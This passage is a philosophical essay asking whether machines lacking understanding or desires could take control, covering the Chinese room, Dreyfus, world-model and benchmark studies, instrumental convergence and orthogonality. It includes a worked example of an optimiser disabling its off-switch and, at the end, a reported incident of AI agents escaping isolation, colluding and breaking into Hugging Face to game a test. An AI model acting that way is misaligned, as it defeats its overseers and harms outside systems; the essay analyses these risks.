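Searle tried his example on AI researchers before he published it, and he recorded their replies and the universities where he heard them. The systems reply came from Berkeley. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

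Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also objected that a stomach processes information at some level of description, so by the systems reply's reasoning we might have to say that stomachs understand things.

Searle's main answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand Chinese, no system inside him can. Such inferences from a whole to its parts often fail. A car isn't spherical, for example, but its ball bearings are. So Searle needs a special reason why part of a person couldn't understand something that the person doesn't. Asking the man doesn't settle the matter, because his answer depends on the language we use. He says no if we ask in English whether he understands Chinese, but if we ask in Chinese, he follows the rules and hands out symbols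 that mean "yes, of course", as a native speaker would.

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about and hammer nails. Its symbols would then be connected to the things they stand for. Searle pointed out that the researchers were conceding that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still understands only his rules. Supporters of this suggestion, known as the robot reply, can answer that a symbol gets its meaning from its causal connections with the world, whether or not the person handling it knows about them.

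In the brain-simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, a program simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions. If we deny that the program understands, it seems we must deny that she does. Searle replaced the computer with a man operating a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to one in her brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to suppose that the man, the pipes or the two together understood Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

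But the pattern of firings determines the woman's answers, so if the simulation reproduces the whole pattern, the power it leaves out makes no difference to what she would say.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's real target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by its material. Functionalists reject the third premise. They can agree that a program on a shelf is only a form, but a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. If those match the causes and effects of understanding, functionalists hold that the process is understanding. Searle thinks something is obviously missing, and he says the systems reply begs the question. Functionalists can say the same about his third premise. No experiment on the room could settle the dispute, because both sides expect the room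 to give the same answers.

### What the thought experiment grants

That agreement about the answers is what matters for control. Suppose the engineers at a dam send the Chinese room their measurements during a flood and ask when to open the gates. The room answers as well as a Chinese expert on rivers would. The engineers follow its advice, so they open the gates at the same times as they would have on the expert's advice, and the water stays at the same level, even though the man in the room doesn't know there is a river. The room's lack of understanding cannot change its answers, so it cannot limit what people do with them.

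In the robot version, there are no engineers to act on the answers. Searle accepts that the robot can respond correctly to obstacles its camera picks up, move about and use tools. He denies only that it means anything by what it does. He also agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as they knew nothing about its insides. The Chinese room alone gives no reason to think that a machine without intrinsic understanding would be bad at controlling things, so Searle's reassurance in 2014 that computers will not rise up depends on his separate claim that they lack real motives.

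People who share Searle's view of meaning sometimes accept this. Hooke, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hermeneutics of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of philosophical papers, call ChatGPT a "functional mimic of speech" and hold that human intelligence involves an intention to reach the truth. They add that analyzing and handling data efficiently requires no such intention. But they are disturbed that people have already surrendered much of their work, culture and government to a limited apparatus that only follows rules.

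Still, Searle assumed the room's fluency for the sake of argument. Schank's programs dealt with restaurants, and nobody in 1980 had a program that could discuss any topic as well as a native speaker. A sceptic may reject the assumption and say that a system without real understanding would eventually give wrong answers, most likely when conditions changed. On this view, functional understanding requires intrinsic understanding. A sceptic who could show this would have a much better case against machines' control than Searle's, because the lack of understanding would affect behaviour.

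### Would the room fail in a changing world?

Hubert Dreyfus, another American philosopher, began making a case of this kind in the 1960s and developed it in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The AI researchers he criticised were trying to write down the facts and rules they assumed people use. Dreyfus, who drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought that skilled people mostly act without them. Someone learning to drive follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the road and may drive worse if she stops to think about the rules.

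Dreyfus also argued that no list of rules could tell a machine which facts are relevant, because any real situation contains an unlimited number of facts and most don't matter. When a bride runs into a tailor's shop with a torn hem, it matters that she needs it mended now, and not whether she has a loyalty card. We could give a machine a rule for such cases, but it would need another rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end. People avoid this regress, Dreyfus thought, because they have bodies with needs and have grown up in a shared way of life, so some things already stand out to them as important. Even recognising a chair draws on this background, since chairs make sense only to creatures that get tired, bend in certain places, and have tables and reasons to sit at them. A machine without such a background would cope only with situations its builders had foreseen.

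The regress threatens programs made of explicit rules about the world. Present language models instead learn an enormous amount about how people live from text, and they have no trouble with Schank's hamburger. Dreyfus saw early on that neural networks might escape his original criticism. Later, he and his brother Stuart argued that any set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways, and that a network would extend them as we do only if it shared our needs and had a body like ours. This is a claim about what networks will do, so we can test it. But control doesn't require a network to extend examples as we do. A controller has to extend its experience in ways that work, and outside human affairs these may differ from the ways that come naturally to people.

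Landgrebe and Smith (2023) make a more recent case in *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Søgaard had argued that language models have "inferential semantics", a grasp of how words and sentences relate to one another, and that with sensors they could also learn "referential semantics", which connects words with things. Landgrebe and Smith reply that inferential semantics is only syntax. They argue that people relate words to reality through their intentions when they speak. Written text keeps only traces of those intentions, in the patterns of its symbols, and training fits an enormous equation to those patterns. They say that calling the result understanding is like defining flying as moving in the air and then jumping up and down to prove you can fly.

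Their case contains two separate claims. The first, which is Searle's, is that the symbols mean nothing to the machine. This places no limit on how the machine can behave. The second is that a model performs well when a question resembles its training data and worse when it doesn't, sometimes inventing journal articles or Swiss valleys. That would limit control, but it is an empirical claim about how far such models generalise, and it doesn't follow from the first. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a machine needs no semantics to classify or translate texts. Not long ago, many people would have said that translation obviously requires understanding. If a machine can translate without understanding, we need a reason to think it couldn't run a power station without it. Landgrebe and Smith's main reason is their argument from the mind's complexity, which is not an argument about meaning.

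### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

The clearest experimental support for the sceptics comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a neural network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the physics behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same predictions, but they also applied to falling apples and cannonballs. The study tested whether the network had learned general laws like Newton's or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

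They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers, which is small by today's standards. For each system, it received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999 on systems it had never seen.

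Vafa and colleagues then gave the model small amounts of data about a new task and looked at how it filled in the rest. Their reasoning was that a physicist who knows Newton's laws will extend a few measurements in a way that fits those laws, so the way a model extends its data should indicate what it has learned. One task was to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law is

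F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions, and they repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and in three of the five the distance did not appear at all. As a check, they gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. From its predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

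So the model could predict where a planet would be next week without anything like a general grasp of gravity. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on records of games nearly always chose legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept enough information for the task it was first trained on and lost some of the rest. Earlier training on game records still helped with another task, raising a transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces on the board from about 75 to 96 per cent.

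This weakness would be a serious problem for a controller. A space agency that wants to move a probe into a new orbit has to know what forces will act on the probe after the engines fire, and being able to predict undisturbed orbits doesn't help much with that. However, Vafa's network never had to control anything, and a system with a single prediction task may not need a world model.

The failure also depended on details of the design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of it to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned this. Inside the trained network, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud, and a network cannot work out a force that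 depends on distance if it represents positions poorly.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions it could use. To find out what it had learned, they searched its internal activity for quantities that varied with known physical ones. When the network could use 100 past positions, it represented the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, as in Kepler's account, almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). When it could use only two, it represented the gravitational force (R² of about 0.999). Two successive positions are enough to calculate the next with Newton's laws, and the restriction left the network few other ways to predict it.

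Other researchers have found internal models in much larger networks. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a language model's internal representations of place names contain a rough map of the world. Such studies don't prove that a network uses what they find. Vafa and colleagues object that many quantities may be readable from a network's activity, and that reading them does not show which ones affect its behaviour. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem by using a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, and they had to know about forces to look for them. But nobody gave their network Newton's laws, and it had no body or way of life. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system without real understanding can only continue familiar patterns.

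### Right definitions and wrong uses

Planets are an artificial test for systems trained mainly on language. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models can use concepts that they define correctly. They named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, the false fronts supposedly put up to impress a passing empress. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

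Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus, so a correct definition is strong evidence that a person can write a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the same inference holds for seven language models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example and 40 per cent when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong roughly 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing (a scaled failure rate of 0.55).

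The models also contradicted themselves. The researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. On the same kind of scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, not very far from guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04. Both did far worse on another test, in which they answered questions they had written themselves and then graded the answers.

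These results are good evidence that a language model can talk about a concept much better than it can apply it. People might fail the same tasks, however. Mancoridis and colleagues responded to this concern with examples of errors that no competent person would make, but human scores would be more convincing. The models they tested are also several generations old, so we can't infer from their scores how today's systems would do.

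A system that explains a rhyme scheme and then breaks it has Potemkin understanding, a deficiency in *functional* understanding. The inconsistency scores suggest that better training can reduce this deficiency. The Chinese room lacks something else, because Searle stipulates that its answers are right whenever a native speaker's would be.

### Learning unfamiliar games

If systems without real understanding fail when conditions change, a good test should put them in conditions that neither they nor their builders have met. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test designed for this purpose by the ARC Prize Foundation, a research organisation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet.

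The test consists of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player sees the grid, takes one of a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and then sees what changed. There are no instructions, and nobody tells the player the goal. The player must explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that a player can rely only on basic ideas such as solid objects, gravity and things that pursue goals. They also ran programs that pressed keys at random for a million steps, to make sure nobody could get past the introductory levels by luck.

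Human testers could solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, so a system that quickly forms a correct idea of the game scores higher than one that tries everything. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. In March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent. The Foundation argued that such systems' reasoning ability was tied to the knowledge they acquired in training, whereas human reasoning was not. This was close to what Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith would have predicted.

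The result stood for less than six months. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent. Both scores come from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes a model each new state of the game and determines what the model can carry over from earlier turns. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself.

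The most widely reported figure was the 99.9 per cent Astra scored in a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses the record when it grows too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 as if they came from the same test. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than the 62.7 it scored in the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. The Standard score of 62.7 is therefore the right one to use when comparing Astra with other models.

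For a question about control, the higher figure is arguably more relevant, because it measures the model together with its memory, and the whole arrangement plays the game. Critics of the Chinese room make a similar point about the man and his notes. This systems reply is correct about control, whether or not it is correct about meaning, because the level of the river depends on everything that goes into the answer.

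ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. On 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median human tester. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Astra, which has no body or childhood, gained a functional understanding of new games by playing them without instructions.

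There are reasons to be cautious about how far the result extends. The Foundation believes that developers' training data had covered its two earlier tests so densely that models no longer needed to adapt to them. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard numbering of colours without being told what the numbers meant. Something similar could have happened here, though the official scores come from games that are not public. The games are also easy in some ways. Nothing moves while the player thinks, a person can finish one in about 20 minutes, and there is no human opponent. Because the designers removed language and culture, the test cannot measure whether a machine has the feel for human affairs that Dreyfus thought only a shared way of life could provide.

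### Which kind of understanding a controller needs

Control requires functional understanding, and a machine would need a great deal of it to take control of much of the world. It would have to deal with banks, armies, weather and frightened people, who would keep changing their behaviour to stop it. Potemkin understanding would be a serious handicap, since a system that could define deterrence but not recognise a bluff, for example, would be easy to beat.

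Nothing so far shows that control also requires intrinsic understanding. Searle's example assumes that a system can answer correctly without it. If he is right, lacking it cannot make a machine worse at control. If he is wrong because answering that well requires grasping the meaning, then a computer that answered that well would have intrinsic understanding. Either way, a machine with every ability that control requires would not fall short because the symbols meant nothing to it.

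The evidence so far doesn't support the remaining possibility, that computers can never acquire enough functional understanding. Vafa's network failed to learn Newton's laws, but a network with different inputs and a shorter memory learned to represent the force. Every AI system failed at a set of games in March, but the best system in September no longer did. Dreyfus may still be right that machines will always be clumsy in the parts of human life that depend on having a body, which could considerably hinder a machine that had to win people over. But his argument is about how a system acquires its sense of what is relevant. It doesn't show that a machine couldn't get a good enough substitute from text, sensors and practice.

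None of this means that machines already have the understanding that large-scale control would take. Solving a new puzzle on a grid is much simpler than managing an economy, and the studies of orbits and definitions show that impressive performance on one task can hide ignorance that another task would expose. Relying on machines' ignorance for safety is also risky, because a system's failure at one task is an equally poor guide to what it, or its successor, will be able to do at the next.

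## Motives: could a machine without desires take control?

A machine might understand banks and power stations well enough to run them but never try to. People who seize power want something, such as wealth, glory or revenge. If computers can't want anything, perhaps even a very capable one would do nothing until somebody gave it instructions, and then do only what they asked. Searle relied on this idea in 2014 when he offered reassurance about robot uprisings.

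### Searle's case against machine motives

Searle was reviewing *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines much cleverer than people might destroy us. Searle's answer begins by distinguishing observer-independent things, which exist whatever anybody thinks about them, from observer-relative things, which exist only while people have certain attitudes to them. The Hedgehog Review (2014) gives mountains as an example of the first and money as an example of the second.

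Searle held that machine computation, like money, depends on observers. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]*, a 2017 blog post, quotes his example of adding 2 and 2. He really computes when he does the sum himself, whether or not anyone is watching. In his pocket calculator, only the electrical changes happen independently of observers, and they count as addition because conscious people interpret them that way. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he drew a similar distinction about information. A conscious mind has it in the original sense, while books, computers and temperature gauges have it only in a derivative one.

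This argument goes further than the Chinese room, in which Searle accepted that the room was running a program. As Preston explains, it implies that we could never discover something carrying out computations without anyone having given it that role.

1. What a machine computes depends on how conscious beings interpret it.
2. Motives don't depend on interpretation. A castaway is hungry even if nobody is there to describe him as hungry.
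3. So computation alone cannot give a machine a motive.
4. Real motives need consciousness, and a computer's hardware doesn't produce consciousness in some other way.

Therefore computers have no motives, and they cannot set out on their own to destroy us.

As with understanding, Searle did not extend this conclusion to every possible machine. He compared an artificial brain that reproduced a real brain's causal powers to an artificial heart, which pumps blood, unlike a computer model of a heart.

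However, the first premise gives no reason to expect a computer to be bad at control. Searle agreed that the electrical changes in a machine are observer-independent, and those changes switch on motors and open valves. A thermostat's temperature gauge may contain information only in his derivative sense, but the thermostat still keeps the room at 20 °C when everyone is out. The heart comparison also works less well for control than for consciousness. A simulated heart can't do a heart's job, but a computer in a pacemaker does control when a heart beats, because that job consists of sending signals at the right times.

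Searle granted that behaviour is enough for winning at chess. He still denied that IBM's computer Deep Blue had literally played chess when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of its queen, its opponent or anything else. Anyone who argues that a machine without desires couldn't take control therefore needs to explain why taking control would require real desires when winning at chess didn't require consciousness.

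Searle held that malice has to be real, but a machine could be dangerous without it. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes him as saying it is easy to imagine somebody programming robots to kill every human they recognise. Such robots would need no motives of their own. He found it unrealistic that computers would do this "on their own, based on their own beliefs and desires".

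So the disagreement is about whether a machine without desires could take control on its own initiative. People might give a machine a harmless task, and taking control might turn out to be an effective way of doing it. No one would have programmed the machine to kill, and it would not have to hate anyone. Searle's argument would rule this out only if a machine needed real desires to move from doing the task to taking control.

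Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines will ever have a will, which fits their wider argument that minds are too complex to reproduce in software. Having a will can mean wanting something and deciding to get it, or it can mean only a tendency to keep bringing about some result, finding another way when the first is blocked. Chess programs already have this tendency within a game. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no computer could have it across a much wider range of situations, or that having it there requires wanting and deciding.

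### Good decisions about the wrong thing

Bostrom tried to keep questions about machine consciousness and intentionality out of his book. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and called the definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning the felt qualities of experience. In a note, he wrote that he was not assuming a machine could have "true intentionality" either. He thought it could, contrary to Searle, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle's argument therefore contradicts Bostrom's opinion about intentionality, but it weakens the case that a superintelligence would be dangerous only if having no mind would make a machine less capable.

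The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the danger without mentioning desires. His concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He measured a decision's quality by how well its expected results score on an objective that people have specified. He pointed out that if the objective leaves out some of the variables a system can change, the system will often set those variables to extreme values.

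Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between wheat fields, a town and the river the water comes from. Each unit on the fields yields 2 tonnes of wheat. The farmers used to put 50 units on the fields, which yielded 100 tonnes, give the town 20 and leave 30 in the river. They now tell the machine to grow as much wheat as possible. It puts all 100 units on the fields and grows 200 tonnes, leaving the town and the river with nothing. It does this because its objective depends on only one of the three amounts, the water on the fields, and not because of any hostility to the town.

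When the town complains, the farmers add a rule that the town must get at least 20 units. The machine then gives the fields 80 units and the town 20, and the river still runs dry. The farmers have to think of everything they care about that competes with the objective, because the machine will sacrifice whatever they leave out. If the fields could use no more than 60 units, taking the last 20 from the river would not serve the objective.

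So far the machine has misused only the control that people gave it. Russell's other point explains why it might seek more. He argued that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the farmers, who miss their river, will switch the machine off after a year and go back to growing 100 tonnes. Over two years, the expected harvest is

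160 + 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 290 tonnes.

If the machine could disable the switch by giving up 10 tonnes of wheat, doing so would make the harvest 160 + 160 − 10 = 310 tonnes. A machine that picks the option with the most wheat will disable the switch, even though it does not fear being turned off.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards a final one. Very different final goals can lead to the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which Bostrom and others call *instrumental convergence*. Price uses the term "dumb optimizer" for a machine that becomes dangerous by pursuing a simple goal, and gives the example of an automated furniture factory. The factory could use a forest, a power supply or a farm to make chairs without hating anyone who depended on them.

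The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a clever machine need not want to dominate anybody. This is a better objection than Searle's, because it doesn't depend on what machines are like inside. Rob Bensinger wrote a reply to Searle for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He agreed that intelligence doesn't determine final goals, but argued that instrumental goals, which are pursued as means to final goals, vary much less. A machine that only wants to calculate the digits of pi could still benefit from more computers, and it would have a reason to remove anyone likely to interrupt it.

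Bensinger compared such a machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. He also described a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when its algorithms made millions of unintended trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Software can therefore do great damage without malice, but these algorithms had influence rather than control, since they weren't steering the firm towards anything. Invasive species are a closer parallel because they keep spreading when conditions change. But natural selection made them good at spreading, while a machine would have to work out from its goal that expansion would help, or acquire the tendency in training.

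Hibbard thought that external behaviour matters and inner processes do not, the reverse of what Searle wrote. He expected great danger from computers that could run the whole world economy and keep everybody company, whatever went on inside them. For example, a machine that acts to win people's approval might change the people instead of doing what they wanted. He also expected people to use powerful machines as weapons in their rivalries and to neglect safety while they competed.

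These replies rebut the claim that danger requires real desires. They don't show that anyone will build a machine like the one in the wheat example, which had a single number to maximise, a complete list of its options and exact predictions of their results. Bensinger also admitted that a machine might need something like human consciousness to match our ability to plan and to model other minds. If so, an unconscious machine would make visibly worse decisions.

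### Whether a clever machine would keep a foolish goal

The dumb optimizer has to be intelligent enough to defeat humanity but never consider whether the chairs are worth having. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that this combination depends on two different meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
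2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, though he qualified it with "more or less". Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if interpreted charitably. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about general intelligence (the kind people have, only more of it) and the second is about instrumental intelligence (the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal).

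Müller and Cannon don't think that using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises would repair the argument. If it means general intelligence, a machine that far exceeds us in every domain should be able to reflect on its goals, including on ethical grounds, and change them, as people sometimes do. If it means instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. A chess program may be far better than any human, but it represents nothing beyond 64 squares, so it can't consider cutting off its opponent's electricity. To become a threat, it would have to consider things outside the game. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. They think taking over the world requires the general's sort of intelligence.

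Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go-playing machine. Those who fear such machines expect it to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they never seem to expect it to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why the machine should reach the first set of conclusions but not the ethical ones.

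In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, and might sometimes do so. But he argues that it would need a standard for deciding whether another goal would be better. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It still has the paperclip goal while it is deciding, so it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it already has.

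A machine would change its goal in some exceptional cases. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser facing an even more powerful machine, which threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would adopt the new goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go machine can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it will correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad. More intelligence would make it harder for the machine to conclude that killing everyone is bad by that standard, just as it makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because both claims are false.

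This is the principled distinction Müller and Cannon asked for. The machine needs a wider model of the world to discover that bribery or disabling a switch would help, but it can compare the results by the standard it already has. In the wheat example, it needs to know about the switch to compare 290 tonnes with 310. However much more it learned about switches, farmers or rivers, that knowledge would not give it a reason to judge results by anything other than the amount of wheat.

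Häggström says people change their goals because they don't know clearly what their goals are, so they try different ones until something suits them. A participant in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper on the forum LessWrong, suggested that ethical reasoning consists of weighing some of our desires against others. For example, someone who gives up a career to look after a parent cared about both beforehand. A machine with only one goal would have nothing to weigh it against, but a machine with many half-formed and conflicting tendencies might revise its goals much as we do. Häggström's argument doesn't show that real machines will have only one goal.

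Müller and Cannon's position would be stronger if moral knowledge alone could motivate action. Hume thought that no belief can move us to act without a desire, while Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and stronger motivation to act on it. Häggström admits that his argument partly assumes Hume's view, because it relies on stable final goals being possible. He says a superintelligence would become moral through intelligence alone only if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act accordingly. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

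Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics. About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards *moral internalism*, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate, or give reasons to act. But Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism wouldn't ensure that a machine acted morally. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that her statements about right and wrong express genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist could conclude only that it had not been sincere.

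There is also some evidence that moral ability and other abilities develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits and suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations depend on each other. That might make an amoral superintelligence unlikely, though still possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending the claim that clever machines *could* have any goal but then relying on the much stronger claim that hostile goals are likely. This criticism is fair, since Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible.

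Dung's better evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which engineers choose a reward function that scores a system's behaviour, and training makes the system better at getting a high score. Engineers can train a sophisticated system on almost any reward function, including a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles forever because this earned more reward than playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. If it couldn't, the training that made a machine capable of taking control would also limit the goals it could have.

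A machine that was bound to give up a trivial goal eventually might still give it up too late, because the goal only has to last as long as a takeover does. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a Go machine that destroys all life, spends 30 million years proving theorems about Go, and only then concludes that Go doesn't matter. Another pointed out that people already pursue very different goals for long periods, from proving Fermat's last theorem to reaching Nirvana.

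Moral insight would not necessarily stop a machine from taking control either. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence would be out of human control. If they are right about its ethics, that would change only how it used its power, and even then the result might not suit us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. A moral machine might then convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) raises a similar worry, that machines might discover some cosmic purpose in which humans play no part.

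Searle's reassurance is hard to combine with Müller and Cannon's. Searle thinks we are safe because computers have no real beliefs or desires. Müller and Cannon's argument is reassuring only if a very intelligent machine would see that its goal was foolish and be moved to change it. A machine with no real desires is unlikely to be moved by moral insight, though it might still behave as if it were. Müller and Cannon also warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they do not claim that we are safe. They admit that they may have made a mistake.

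### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model.

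*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a several-day attack that AI agents coordinated on a message board nobody had authorised. An agent here is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself with software tools. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

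The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and the investigators found no sign that they were mainly trying to harm Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's own summary (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had already attributed the break-in to the "pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and not to malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

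This is much closer to Russell's account of the danger than to an uprising. The agents had a test to pass, and other people's computers were among the things they could use to pass it. Searle could accept all these findings and still deny that the agents wanted anything. But Hugging Face was broken into whether or not the agents had real motives, and settling that question would not have taught its engineers how to prevent another break-in.

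The incident should not be treated as a small takeover, because OpenAI had asked the agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so breaking into systems was close to their assigned work. Getting into a company's systems for a few days is also very different from controlling the company. Evidence about the agents' purpose is limited too, since the investigators had to infer it largely from records of what the agents wrote and did, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier.

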